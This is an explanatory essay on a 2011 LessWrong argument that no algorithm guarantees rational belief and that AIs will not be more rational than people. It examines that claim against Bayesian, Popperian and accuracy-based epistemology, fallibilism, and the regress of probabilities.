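# Can any algorithm guarantee rational beliefs? The argument that there is no privileged road to truth, and what it implies for AI

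## The claim and the exchange it comes from

According to the no-privileged-road argument, no procedure guarantees true or rational belief, so an AI reasoner has no assured advantage over a person. The argument grew out of the epistemology, or theory of knowledge, of Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people guess and criticise their guesses, never justifying them. Popper called this view critical rationalism, and it is a form of fallibilism, the view that any belief, and any method of reaching beliefs, may be mistaken. In April 2011 a follower of Popper applied it to AI on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI where most regular members favoured a rival account of knowledge based on probability theory.

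The thread, *Popperian Decision making*, opened with a post by a user called curi on how people can make decisions without first justifying them. One reader replied that "epistemology" could mean asking which rulebook a human should follow to have rational beliefs, or which algorithm a program should run to arrive at them. (An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement.) The reader thought the question about programs was the right one, because an answer made only of words leaves the hard steps unexplained, which makes it difficult to tell whether the answer is right, wrong or meaningless. The reader also thought a clear answer about programs ought to clear up whatever still puzzled people about themselves.

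Curi rejected both questions. He wrote that epistemology is the study of what knowledge is, how people create it and how they sort good ideas from bad ones. Popper's epistemology has no set of rules, because wanting such rules means wanting an authority to justify beliefs. Curi then commented on AI.

Curi is Elliot Temple, a writer on philosophy. The account's LessWrong page displays that name. In 2011, curi called the website Fallible Ideas his own, and Temple (2017), in *Exercise*, signed a mailing-list message with its address. Temple has since developed a philosophy he calls Critical Fallibilism, which builds mostly on Popper.

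### The five claims

Taken apart, the passage makes these claims:

1. No algorithm automatically arrives at rational beliefs. There is "no privileged road to truth".
2. AIs will usually lack a few human flaws, such as caring whether they are fat, but there is no particular reason to expect correct ideas to replace those flaws.
3. AIs will make new mistakes of their own. They are like children left on a deserted island to form their own culture, who would avoid various mistakes of our culture and make others.
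4. The rationality of AIs, like that of the next generation of humans, depends mainly on how rational their education is.
5. AIs will not be more rational than people.

Temple accepted that machines might think, and told the same reader that he knew of no reason why an AI could not work on Popperian lines. It would need separate parts to generate conjectures, generate criticisms and evaluate those criticisms. He said nobody had built one, partly because there are few Popperians and partly because they do not try to make their philosophy formal, which makes it hard to turn into code.

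In the original, claim (5) comes directly after claim (1), but (1) does not imply it, because (5) compares AIs with people and (1) only compares algorithms with perfection. Suppose a program gets one question in a thousand wrong and a person gets one in ten wrong. Neither is guaranteed to be right, so (1) holds, but (5) is false. Claim (1) is also compatible with comparative guarantees. Someone might prove that a certain program never does worse than a certain person on some class of questions, without proving that the program is always right.

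Claims (2) and (3) do not rule out AIs becoming more rational than we are. If AIs swap our mistakes for new ones, the new ones may still be fewer or milder. The children on the island might end up with a worse culture than ours or a better one, and the analogy gives no way to tell which. Claim (4) suggests that AIs could become more rational than we are. If education decides how rational a mind becomes, better education could make the next generation more rational than the present one, and presumably do the same for an AI.

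So (5) needs a further premise. The premise could be that the new mistakes will be at least as many and as serious as the old ones, or that the design of a mind makes no lasting difference, so an AI and a person with equally good educations end up equally rational. Temple relied on the second premise. He held that people and any real AI are universal knowledge creators, meaning minds that can create any knowledge that any other mind can create, and that such minds can unlearn any bias they start with. Even then, the conclusion holds only if nobody educates the AI better than people educate each other.

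A milder reading of (5) is that nobody has yet given a good reason to expect AIs to be more rational. This claim is easier to defend, but it is about the evidence available in 2011, and new evidence could overturn it.

In the first objection to the passage in *Popperian Decision making*, another reader criticized much the same weakness, saying that Temple was assuming things about minds that nobody had built. The reader argued that an AI's makers decide whether its hardware has biases, and that an AI with biases of its own might still be "orders of magnitude more rational" than a human being. Temple answered that any assumptions he made were deliberate, and brought up universality. The reader objected that if humans are universal and also have biases, universality cannot rule biases out. Temple replied that biases matter little in the long term, because a universal mind can correct them.

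The objection's point about makers is the weaker one, since makers can keep out only the biases they know how to detect. Its point about degrees is much stronger, because even if AIs will make mistakes, as Temple claims, the size of those mistakes is still open. But this doesn't establish the opposite of (5). A third participant remarked that an AI might equally be orders of magnitude *less* rational, and the objector agreed at once. Neither side pointed to an AI system that could have been used to test the question.

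### Hume's problem and Bayes' rule

The dispute behind this exchange is much older than AI and concerns induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies that expectation. Logic alone does not, because a morning without a sunrise would not contradict any number of earlier sunrises. Adding the premise that the future resembles the past makes the argument circular, because the only evidence for that premise is that it has held so far, and relying on that evidence is itself induction.

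Observations also don't pick out a single theory. A review of one of Popper's books, *Conjectures and Refutations* (2011), compares the belief that they do to intelligence tests in which people have to give the next number in a sequence. Most people continue 2, 4, 8 with 16, by doubling. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then gives 14. Infinitely many other rules fit as well.

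Popper agreed with Hume that induction has no justification, but he went further and concluded that people never learn by induction. In his view, they guess, then use observation and argument to find errors in their guesses. In *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, the LessWrong thread that set off the dispute, one participant objected that without induction we would not even know whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The Popperian answer was that induction is impossible, so it cannot be the source of anything we know.

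Most of the forum's regulars started from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It gives the probability that a hypothesis H deserves once some evidence E has come in:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The term P(H) is the prior, the probability that the reasoner gave to the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had taught the rule to many of its readers with a medical example in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who do not. Among 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 women without cancer also test positive.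 The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. Most doctors who try the problem answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right.

The positive result raises the probability from 1% to 7.8%, but the final figure depends on the prior. If only one woman in a million had the disease, a woman with the same result would have about an eight in a million chance of having it. The rule gives a way to revise a prior but not a way to get one. Yudkowsky jokes that one should never ask where priors come from, then adds more seriously that priors are right or wrong like any other belief, and that people can check them against reality. That is fairly easy for breast cancer, because someone can count cases, but it is much less clear what to count for a new theory in physics.

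### Why the two camps disagreed

Bayes' rule appealed to people who wanted to build AI partly because it is mathematics. The reader who posed the two questions in *Popperian Decision making* would have accepted an idealised method that no computer could run exactly, as long as it was precisely defined and programs could approximate it. Popper's advice to guess and criticise was not precisely defined. Someone who already thinks well can follow it, but a programmer has to know what counts as a criticism.

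Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that nothing else can work. In a Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he says that no process can yield an accurate map of the world unless it has Bayesian structure somewhere inside, even if it never represents a probability, just as a car cannot run without dissipating entropy. He calls this a law. *The Credence Assumption*, a later critique, disputes that word. It argues that the laws of physics bind everyone, whereas a reasoner is free to reject the assumptions behind the Bayesian "laws", and that nothing in physics requires uncertainty to take the form of a single number.

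Temple had made a similar argument in *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, which he posted shortly before the passage on AI. Forum members had sent him to the opening chapters of a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which they regarded as a proof of the Bayesian view. Jaynes begins with a policeman who draws a conclusion that his evidence does not strictly entail, and asks the reader to grant that the conclusion has "a certain degree of validity". Temple would not grant this. All the later mathematics depends on it, so he thought the mathematics proves nothing to someone who does not accept it. He asked how evidence that supports a theory differs from evidence that is merely consistent with it.

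A Bayesian would answer that evidence supports a theory when the evidence is more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. If a test comes out positive for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people, a positive result is consistent with illness but doesn't support it. This answer works well for mammograms but less well for a deep scientific theory, because "if it is false" covers every alternative that anyone might ever think of, and nobody knows how probable the evidence is under all of those. Popperians add that any probability a person gives to a theory would itself need justifying, and so on without end.

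Their other complaint was about explanation. In *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, a defender of Popper objected to the idea of a mind that takes in a stream of data and looks for the shortest description that predicts the rest. The defender argued that science starts from problems, and that people need a theory before they can know which data to collect. People also reject most theories for being bad explanations, without waiting for a failed prediction. Someone in the thread asked what makes an explanation good and how an AI could recognise one. The Popperians pointed to the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to change while it still solves the same problem. This is helpful advice for a scientist, but it is still far from something that could be written as a program.

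Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, states the general Popperian position that justification "in any degree" is not central to rationality, or even important to it. Miller argues that the question of what theories are based on has no solution, and that people should instead work on how to expose their shortcomings, which they can do.

Some of the hostility came from misreading. Yudkowsky had written that a Bayesian revolution was "dethroning" Popper, and he attributed to Popper the view that observation can definitely refute a theory but never definitely confirm it. He argued that Bayes' rule explains what is right in this view. If a theory gives an observation a probability of 0.0001% and its rivals give it 1%, the observation shifts the odds against the theory by a factor of 10,000, far more than a successful prediction usually shifts them in a theory's favor.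 Refutation is therefore strong evidence, but still probabilistic. In *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, Temple objected that Popper had never believed in definite refutation and thought that people can be wrong about a refutation, as about anything else. Temple accepted Bayes' theorem as mathematics and denied only that it matters much to epistemology.

The Bayesian and Popperian views may be compatible. One participant in *Popperian Decision making* suggested treating the assumptions behind Bayesian reasoning as conjectures that have so far survived criticism. The statistician Andrew Gelman also thinks the two views can be reconciled. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper* (2015), he calls naive Popperianism bad and naive anti-Popperianism just as bad.

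The two sides disagreed less about claim (1) than the tone of the threads suggests. Yudkowsky had written, in a passage that a reader quoted to Temple, that the rules of Bayesian updating "do not of themselves solve the problem of induction". Under his 2008 essay *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, a commenter claimed that no Bayesian program could take in all the right data and produce garbage. The reply, which the commenter credits to Yudkowsky, was that it could: "All it needs is the wrong prior." A program that starts with an absurdly small probability for the sunrise will not come to expect one, however many mornings it watches. But Bayesians also think reasoners differ by degrees in how good their priors are, how much evidence they take in and how accurately they calculate. A machine could beat a person on all of these and still have no guarantee of truth, which is why a forum of Bayesians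 could accept (1) and find (5) bizarre.

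## What counts as a rational belief, and what a procedure could guarantee

Whether claim (1) holds depends on what "rational" means, but the 2011 passage moves from "rational beliefs" to "truth" within two sentences and defines neither. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an essay written as background to an argument about machine superintelligence, describes epistemic rationality first as forming true beliefs and then as following the laws of logic and probability theory. These are not equivalent, since people sometimes follow the laws and form false beliefs, or break them and turn out to be right. The essay connects the two with the weaker claim that breaking the laws lowers a person's chances of reaching true beliefs.

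### Five meanings of "rational"

People who call a belief rational may mean any of these things:

- The belief is true.
- It is justified, meaning that something supports it and entitles the person to hold it.
- It is coherent, meaning that the probabilities the person gives to this and other claims agree with the laws of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, for example.
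- It is calibrated. This is really a property of many beliefs together: the person's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that claims given 70% come true 70% of the time.
- It is open to correction, meaning that the person would drop it on meeting a good enough objection.

A belief can be true without being rational. Someone who picks the winner of a horse race because they like its name has a true belief but hardly a rational one. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that an ideally rational thinker would not believe "everything true", because rationality is about reacting correctly to the evidence one has. He compares two people who become highly confident of the same conclusion, Cherry through flawless reasoning and Kelly through her usual blunders. He counts Cherry's confidence as more rational, even if both women think equally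 well of their own reasoning and have equal reason to doubt it.

A nineteenth-century physicist who believed Newton's theory of gravity is in the opposite position. The theory had passed a great many tests, but it is strictly false, and Einstein's has since replaced it. Hardly anyone would call the physicist irrational. Popper's followers would deny that the tests justified the belief, but they could still call the physicist rational for exposing it to criticism.

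False beliefs also differ in how much damage they do. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) compares Copernicus, who thought the earth's orbit was a circle, with Kepler, who thought it was an ellipse. Both were wrong, because the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse. But Kepler's false belief supported many more true ones, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun differs between seasons.

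A consistent conspiracy theory is coherent but has few other marks of rational belief. Someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landings can give that claim a probability of 99% and its denial 1%, treat every photograph as a forgery and every witness as an accomplice, and never break a law of probability. Objections usually don't change such a person's mind, because they take every objection as further evidence of the plot. In the extreme case, they give the official account a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by other numbers.

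A forecaster who gives every claim a probability of 50% is calibrated as long as half of the claims come true, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which ones will. Joyce gives an example with four claims, two of them true. One forecaster gives all four 50%. Another gives the true claims 100% and the false ones 10% and 0%. Joyce scores calibration with a method from the meteorologist A. Murphy, which groups each forecaster's claims by stated probability and compares that probability with the share of the group that is true. The first forecaster gets a perfect score, because all four claims are in one group at 50% and half of them are true. The second forecaster's numbers are all closer to the truth, but the score is slightly worse because the false claim given 10% forms a group by itself.

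Aiming for calibration can even give people a reason to ignore evidence. Joyce imagines someone considering four claims, two of which are true. They have strong evidence for the two true claims and give each 90%, and they give the other two 50%. They then learn that exactly two of the four are true. They should lower the other two almost to zero, but they could be sure of perfect calibration by lowering the first two to 50% instead, since half of the four claims are true.

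Coherence and calibration make sense only for people who put numbers on their beliefs, which many critical rationalists refuse to do. Openness to correction is closer to what they mean by rationality. But openness concerns how someone holds a belief more than the belief itself, and a child who believes in Father Christmas may be open to correction.

### A guarantee that can be had

Coherence comes with a precise guarantee. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. Their error is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. If it rains, the error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Someone who says 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so the first person could have done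 better without knowing anything about the weather.

The comparison is fair only if both people have opinions about the same claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) notes that someone who assigns 0.5 to the claim and has no opinion about its denial does better still, at 0.25, because there are fewer errors to add up.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result, and a drawing shows why it holds. One axis gives the probability of the claim and the other gives the probability of its denial. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5). Squared error is squared distance from the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either end of the line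 is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5) plus the squared distance from there to the end. Moving onto the line therefore lowers the squared error by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, whether it rains or not. With more claims, the line becomes a shape in more dimensions, but moving to its nearest point still lowers the error in every possible case.

In De Finetti's argument, someone who cares only about money receives a dollar for stating some probabilities and pays back part of it, depending on their squared error. A person with incoherent probabilities is certain to pay back more than necessary. Critics objected that losing money has nothing to do with whether beliefs are true. Joyce answered them with an argument that doesn't involve money. He set out six conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet. One is that moving a single probability closer to the truth always makes a person more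 accurate, which rules out calibration as a measure. He then proved that, on any measure that meets all six, for every incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is more accurate in every possible world.

Later mathematicians and philosophers proved a version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that has different conditions. In this version, the measure must not jump when probabilities change slightly, and anyone with coherent probabilities must expect them to score better than any alternative. The proof also shows that no *coherent* set of probabilities has a rival that does at least as well in every possible world and better in some.

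This second result is why coherence does not guarantee truth. The argument rules out incoherent probabilities but gives no reason to prefer one coherent set to another, even when one of them is the conspiracy theorist's. If the landings were real, giving 0.99 to a hoax and 0.01 to real landings has an error of about 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent 0.6 and 0.6. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is certain to be more accurate, but most coherent sets may be less accurate.

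The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection from the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and assigns a probability of 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every pair of probabilities that is certain to be more accurate gives heads a number other than 0.7, which conflicts with the evidence. Changing tails to 0.3 would make the probabilities add up to 1 and keep heads at 0.7, but if the coin lands tails, the error would be 0.98 instead of 0.65. So the accuracy argument can show that someone's probabilities are faulty without showing which one to change.

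The result also assumes that beliefs do not affect the facts they are about. If a mind reader controls the facts and makes everyone inaccurate except people who hold one particular incoherent pair of probabilities, then holding that pair is more accurate than holding any coherent one.

### A ladder of guarantees

A guarantee is a property that someone has proved a procedure's results to have, under stated assumptions. From strongest to weakest, a procedure might be:

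1. *Never wrong.* Every answer it gives is true.
2. *Right in the end.* It may make mistakes, but at some point it makes its last one, even if nobody can tell when.
3. *Right if stated assumptions hold.* The figure of 7.8% for the woman with a positive mammogram is right if the screening statistics are right and apply to her.
4. *Never incoherent.* Its probabilities always obey the laws of probability.
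5. *Nearly as good as the best available method.* Over many predictions, its total error is only slightly larger than that of the best method in some given set. Learning theorists have proved results of this kind.
6. *Better than a given person.* It makes fewer or smaller errors than that person on some class of questions.

The order is rough. A program that never answers makes no errors, but it doesn't beat anyone either. A coherent program may do worse than an incoherent person. But a program nearly as good as the best method in a set is at worst slightly less accurate than anyone who uses a method from that set.

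Avoiding all error may not even be a sensible goal. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose can know in advance that 999 of these beliefs are true and one is false. Holding none of them would avoid one error but give up 999 true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such lotteries to show that it can be best to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, unless errors count for far more than truths.

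Claim (1) must rule out a procedure that is never wrong. That alone would hardly be interesting, because the Bayesians on LessWrong agreed with it. The claim must also rule out a procedure that is guaranteed to be right eventually about the world in general. It can't rule out procedures that are right if stated assumptions hold, since the mammogram calculation is one. For these, Temple has to argue that any assumptions strong enough to lead to the truth are themselves guesses that may be wrong. As with priors, this is a more serious problem for a new theory in physics than for mammograms.

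Claim (1) can be true even if a procedure offers the other guarantees. A program could be perfectly coherent, keep up with the best available method and predict the weather better than any living person, and still not be a privileged road to truth. But claim (5), that AIs will not be more rational than people, needs a further premise that rules out even the weakest guarantee on the ladder, at least across enough people and questions.

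Whether claim (1) is true also depends on what "rational" means. If it meant "calibrated", the claim would be false. When a program is asked about every claim and its denial, exactly half of those statements are true, so a program that always assigns 50% is guaranteed to be calibrated. If "rational" meant "coherent", claim (1) would be false at least for short lists of statements, since a program can replace any incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Claim (1) is plausible only if "rational" refers to truth, or to some standard that leads to truth.

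*The Credence Assumption* argues, more radically, that a perfect decision rule would be undesirable even if someone had one, because it would end critical discussion. That worry might apply to a procedure that is never wrong, but one that is merely coherent leaves almost everything open to argument.

### Can a reasoner with doubts about itself meet every ideal?

Even perfect coherence may be the wrong requirement, because it demands full confidence in every truth of logic, and Christensen argues that such confidence is sometimes irrational. He imagines that he has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times, his palms sweaty with excitement. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko, a friend he has just had coffee with, has been slipping a drug into people's cups. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors, and most of them notice nothing except unusually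 sweaty palms. The other 1% are immune.

Suppose that Christensen is immune to the drug and his proof is correct. He thinks it would still be irrational for him to remain certain, given the evidence that he has made a mistake. He could argue that the proof establishes the theorem, and therefore that he made no mistake in believing it. But someone whose proof was full of errors could say the same and feel just as sure. Christensen also has reason for doubt without the drug. He remembers making mistakes when balancing his checkbook, and thinks that is reason enough not to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct.

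An ideal reasoner that never makes mistakes has the same problem, because it would also have to know that it never makes them. A perfect record so far doesn't rule out a future error, and a reasoner can't detect many of its own impairments. Counting its successes doesn't help either, because it has to use its own judgment to identify them. If it is certain of 10,000 theorems and concludes that it has been right 10,000 times in a row, it is like a driver who learns the fuel level from the gauge and then concludes that the gauge is accurate.

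Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict for reasoners with limited information: obeying logic, fitting beliefs to the evidence, and letting confidence in a conclusion reflect how reliable one thinks one's reasoning is. He calls the result Murphy's Law for epistemology. If a belief about a theorem might have gone wrong, it has gone wrong in some way, because the reasoner either ignores a possible error or falls short of the certainty that logic demands.

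The accuracy argument for coherence does not help the logician who may have drunk the coffee. A theorem is true in every possible world, so full confidence in it is certain to score better than any doubt. But to follow this advice, the logician would have to know that the statement is a theorem, and the possibility of having been drugged puts that in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a more ordinary example, in which an eyewitness who saw someone up close learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. No general rule obviously determines how much weight the witness should give this against what they saw.

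*Popperian Decision making* discusses a related worry, whether a program should trust its own record of the probabilities it has assigned. One participant gave an engineer's answer, that anyone who doesn't trust the transistors should add error correction to them and leave the software alone. This can make faults extremely rare. If three computers check a proof, and each independently misses an error one time in a thousand, all three miss it one time in a billion. But the chance is still not zero, the computers' errors may not be independent, and error correction in the hardware doesn't fix mistakes in the program.

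The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that an ideally rational agent does not need reasoning to extend its knowledge, because it already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Such an agent would have no proof that a drug could corrupt. Christensen would answer that a drug or a demon could also make a falsehood seem self-evident. In any case, people and computers do need reasoning to extend their knowledge.

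Fallibilism faces a similar difficulty, since anyone who thinks every method may be mistaken has to include their own. Some theories of rationality imply that people should sometimes doubt the theory itself, and critics call such theories self-defeating. Christensen argues in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* that the standard form of this objection depends on principles that forbid people to hold beliefs they consider irrational, and that there are good reasons to doubt such principles.

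The best reply to Murphy's Law is probably to accept the conflict and ask how much it reduces accuracy. Christensen himself still treats coherence as an ideal, to be balanced against others as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. A reasoner that gives a true theorem 0.999 and its denial 0.001 has a squared error of 0.000002. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an error of 0.02, which is 10,000 times as large. If the first reasoner's greater confidence reflects more careful checking, it comes closer to obeying logic without ignoring its own fallibility.

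## Popper's argument that no source of belief has authority

Popper set out his case against privileged roads to truth in *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture to the British Academy in January 1960. British empiricists such as Francis Bacon, John Locke and Hume held that all knowledge ultimately comes from observation, while continental rationalists such as René Descartes thought it comes from ideas that the intellect grasps clearly and distinctly. Popper thought both sides made the same mistake of wanting a source that people could trust without further question.

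### Old authorities and new ones

Popper first attacks the doctrine that truth is manifest, which holds that people can always recognise the truth when it is in plain view. Descartes argued that God would not deceive us, so whatever we clearly and distinctly see to be true must be true. Bacon, as Popper reads him, treated nature as an open book that a mind free of prejudice cannot misread.

Anyone who believes that truth is manifest, or plain to see, has to explain why people are so often wrong. The usual explanation is that something has corrupted their minds, such as their own prejudices, scheming priests or a capitalist press. Popper calls this the conspiracy theory of ignorance. He credits the belief in manifest truth with encouraging people to think for themselves, and even with making modern science possible, but he also thinks it breeds fanatics, because it implies that people who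 deny the truth must be wicked. His own explanation is that truth is often hard to find, and that false beliefs can survive for thousands of years without anyone conspiring to protect them.

Bacon and Descartes wanted to free people from the authority of Aristotle and the Bible. Popper argues that they only replaced it with new authorities, the senses for Bacon and the intellect for Descartes. Each of them divided a person into a part that never errs and a part that causes every error. But Descartes's physics, which he built entirely on ideas he found clear and distinct, was mistaken, and Greek philosophers already knew that the senses mislead people. These failures show that neither the senses nor the intellect is infallible, though they don't show how often either one errs.

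### Tracing a report in The Times

An empiricist might accept that observations can mislead but still hold that every justified belief can be traced back to them. Popper tests this with a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister has decided to return to London several days early. A reader who is asked how she knows this says she read it in the paper. The empiricist replies that the paper must have got the news from somewhere, and that anyone who keeps asking will eventually reach an eyewitness.

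Popper thinks the questions would multiply instead. How does the reader know that the paper was *The Times* and not one that looks similar? The editor might explain that someone telephoned from the Prime Minister's office. Then who took the call, and how did he know that the voice belonged to an official? Any witness relies on knowledge of people, places, language and customs that he did not get from the event he is reporting. That knowledge has its own sources, so the inquiry never reaches pure observation. It becomes an infinite regress, in which every answer raises another question.

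In practice, a reader who doubted the report would check the fact itself, perhaps by calling a friend in the Prime Minister's office. Popper concludes that empiricists confuse a belief's origin with its validity. Knowing where a statement came from usually doesn't settle whether it is true, although a word's history can help settle what it means. Scientists who doubt an experimental result repeat the experiment instead of questioning whoever watched it the first time. Popper makes an exception for history, where the only way to test a claim may be to examine the documents behind it.

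The telephone call is a weaker example than Popper suggests, since the friend is another source. Ringing him is worthwhile only if he is more likely to confirm the news when it is true than when it is false. Popper could reply that the friend may also be wrong and that nobody has to treat his answer as final. That is reasonable, but the reader still rings a friend in the office rather than a stranger because she thinks the friend is better placed to know.

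### Looking for errors instead of sources

Popper compares the question of which sources are best with the old political question of who should rule. He thinks both call for an authoritarian answer. He would replace the political question with how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, and the question about sources with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" His short answer to the latter is to criticise guesses, including our own.

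Rejecting authoritative sources does not mean giving up on truth, because a belief can only be an error if there is a truth that it misses. Popper thinks people can aim at the truth without ever being certain that they have reached it. He quotes the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that even a man who happened to utter the final truth would not know it.

The new question can be answered only if people can recognise an error without first knowing the truth. Popper's seventh thesis is that there are signs of error, but no criterion of truth by which people can reliably pick out true statements. Obscurity or confusion may be a sign of error, though a clear idea may also be false. Coherent beliefs can be false too, as the believer in faked moon landings shows, but inconsistency establishes that something is false. If one witness reports that a train left before noon and another that it left after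 noon, at least one is wrong.

But the inconsistency does not show which witness to disbelieve. People can also think they see an inconsistency where there isn't one, perhaps because the witnesses meant different trains. Popper allows for this, and writes only that such signs may reveal errors "if we are lucky". So his argument gives no guaranteed way to find errors either.

Popper also opposed starting again from nothing, as Descartes had tried to do. In his fourth thesis, he calls tradition by far the most important source of knowledge, apart from inborn knowledge. People learn most of what they know, including how to criticise, from example, books and what others tell them. Every part of a tradition is open to criticism, but critics work by modifying knowledge they already have.

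This thesis fits poorly with Temple's comparison between AIs and children on a desert island. If Popper is right about tradition, the children would escape some of our mistakes but lose most of our knowledge, including what we have learned about finding mistakes. They would probably end up much worse off than we are, and a mind that inherited our traditions would not be in their position.

### The regress in the 2011 thread

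Temple opens *Popperian Decision making* with a more general version of the regress. Justifying a theory T0 requires another theory, T1, which requires T2, and so on forever. If T25 turns out to be wrong, T24 loses its justification, then T23, all the way back to T0. The only ways to avoid the regress are to stop at an arbitrary starting point or to argue in a circle. Temple concludes that every theory of knowledge that requires justification is false.

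*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) traces the argument to the Greek philosopher Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century. Agrippa's trilemma is that anyone who defends a belief must give reasons without end, stop somewhere or argue in a circle. The ancient sceptics took this as grounds for suspending judgment. Temple, following Popper, concludes instead that people should keep their theories and stop trying to justify them.

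Temple also considers someone who settles for probability. They give a theory a probability of 99.999%. That figure might be wrong, so they give it a 99.99999% probability of being right, and then give that second figure an 80% probability of being right. Temple objects that the series never ends, and that if it does stop after a very large number of steps, the probability that the first theory is correct is "arbitrarily small". He compares this to rolling dice when a single loss ruins everything. Even with very good odds, someone who rolls often enough will eventually lose.

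### Why the probabilities need not shrink to zero

Clarence Irving Lewis and Bertrand Russell had already made the second of these arguments, which is mistaken. Lewis, an American philosopher, argued in 1929 that nothing can be probable unless something is certain, because an endless chain of merely probable claims would reduce the first claim's probability to zero. Russell argued much the same in 1948. Both multiplied the probabilities along the chain. If each probability is 0.99, the product does approach zero, falling to about 0.37 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

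But multiplying leaves out the possibility that a claim is true even though the claim supporting it is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the example of a bacterium called Barbara, which may or may not have a certain trait. Experiments have shown that a bacterium has the trait with probability 0.99 if its mother has it and 0.04 if its mother lacks it. So Barbara's probability of having it is

P(Barbara) = 0.99 × P(mother) + 0.04 × (1 − P(mother)) = 0.04 + 0.95 × P(mother)

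The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way, and so on back through the earlier generations. If the mother's probability is 0.8, Barbara's is 0.04 + 0.76, which is also 0.8. If the mother's probability differs from 0.8, Barbara's is closer to 0.8, because each generation passes on only 95% of the difference. The table gives Barbara's probability for two different assumptions about her earliest ancestor.

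| Generations between Barbara and the earliest ancestor | Ancestor's probability is 0.70 | Ancestor's probability is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 |
| 25 | 0.774 | 0.840 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| No limit | 0.800 | 0.800 |

In an endless chain, Barbara's probability is exactly 0.8, with no need for a first ancestor whose probability someone already knows. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations".

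Temple's version reaches zero only if the 0.04 becomes 0, so that a claim has no chance of being true once its support fails. Temple tacitly assumes this when he remarks that a single loss ruins everything, but it conflicts with his own description. He writes that if the figure of 99.999% is wrong, the right figure could be "90% or 1%", neither of which is zero. Suppose that 99.999% has an 80% chance of being right, and that the theory's probability is otherwise 50%. The theory's overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.99999 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 90%. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that Temple's stack of probabilities about probabilities has the same mathematical form as Barbara's chain of claims about bacteria.

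Even with the hidden assumption, the product doesn't always reach zero. If the doubts shrink fast enough, as in 0.99 × 0.9999 × 0.999999 and so on, the product stays close to 0.99 however many terms follow. Temple's argument works only if the doubts remain substantial at every level.

In Barbara's case, the probability that *every* bacterium in the line has the trait does shrink to zero. Likewise, someone who makes thousands of estimates has almost certainly got at least one wrong. Temple is right about that, but the theory at the bottom of the stack can still be very probable.

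The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out the error to Lewis and Russell. Russell conceded in a letter of 1949. Lewis doubted that the correction would help and challenged Reichenbach to produce an endless chain that did not go to zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so. The philosopher Dennis Dieks has since suggested that Lewis may have had in mind only chains in which the missing term is negligible. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that Lewis never mentioned such a restriction, and that it would make his argument apply to far fewer cases. The same is true of Temple, who presented his argument as a refutation of nearly every theory of knowledge.

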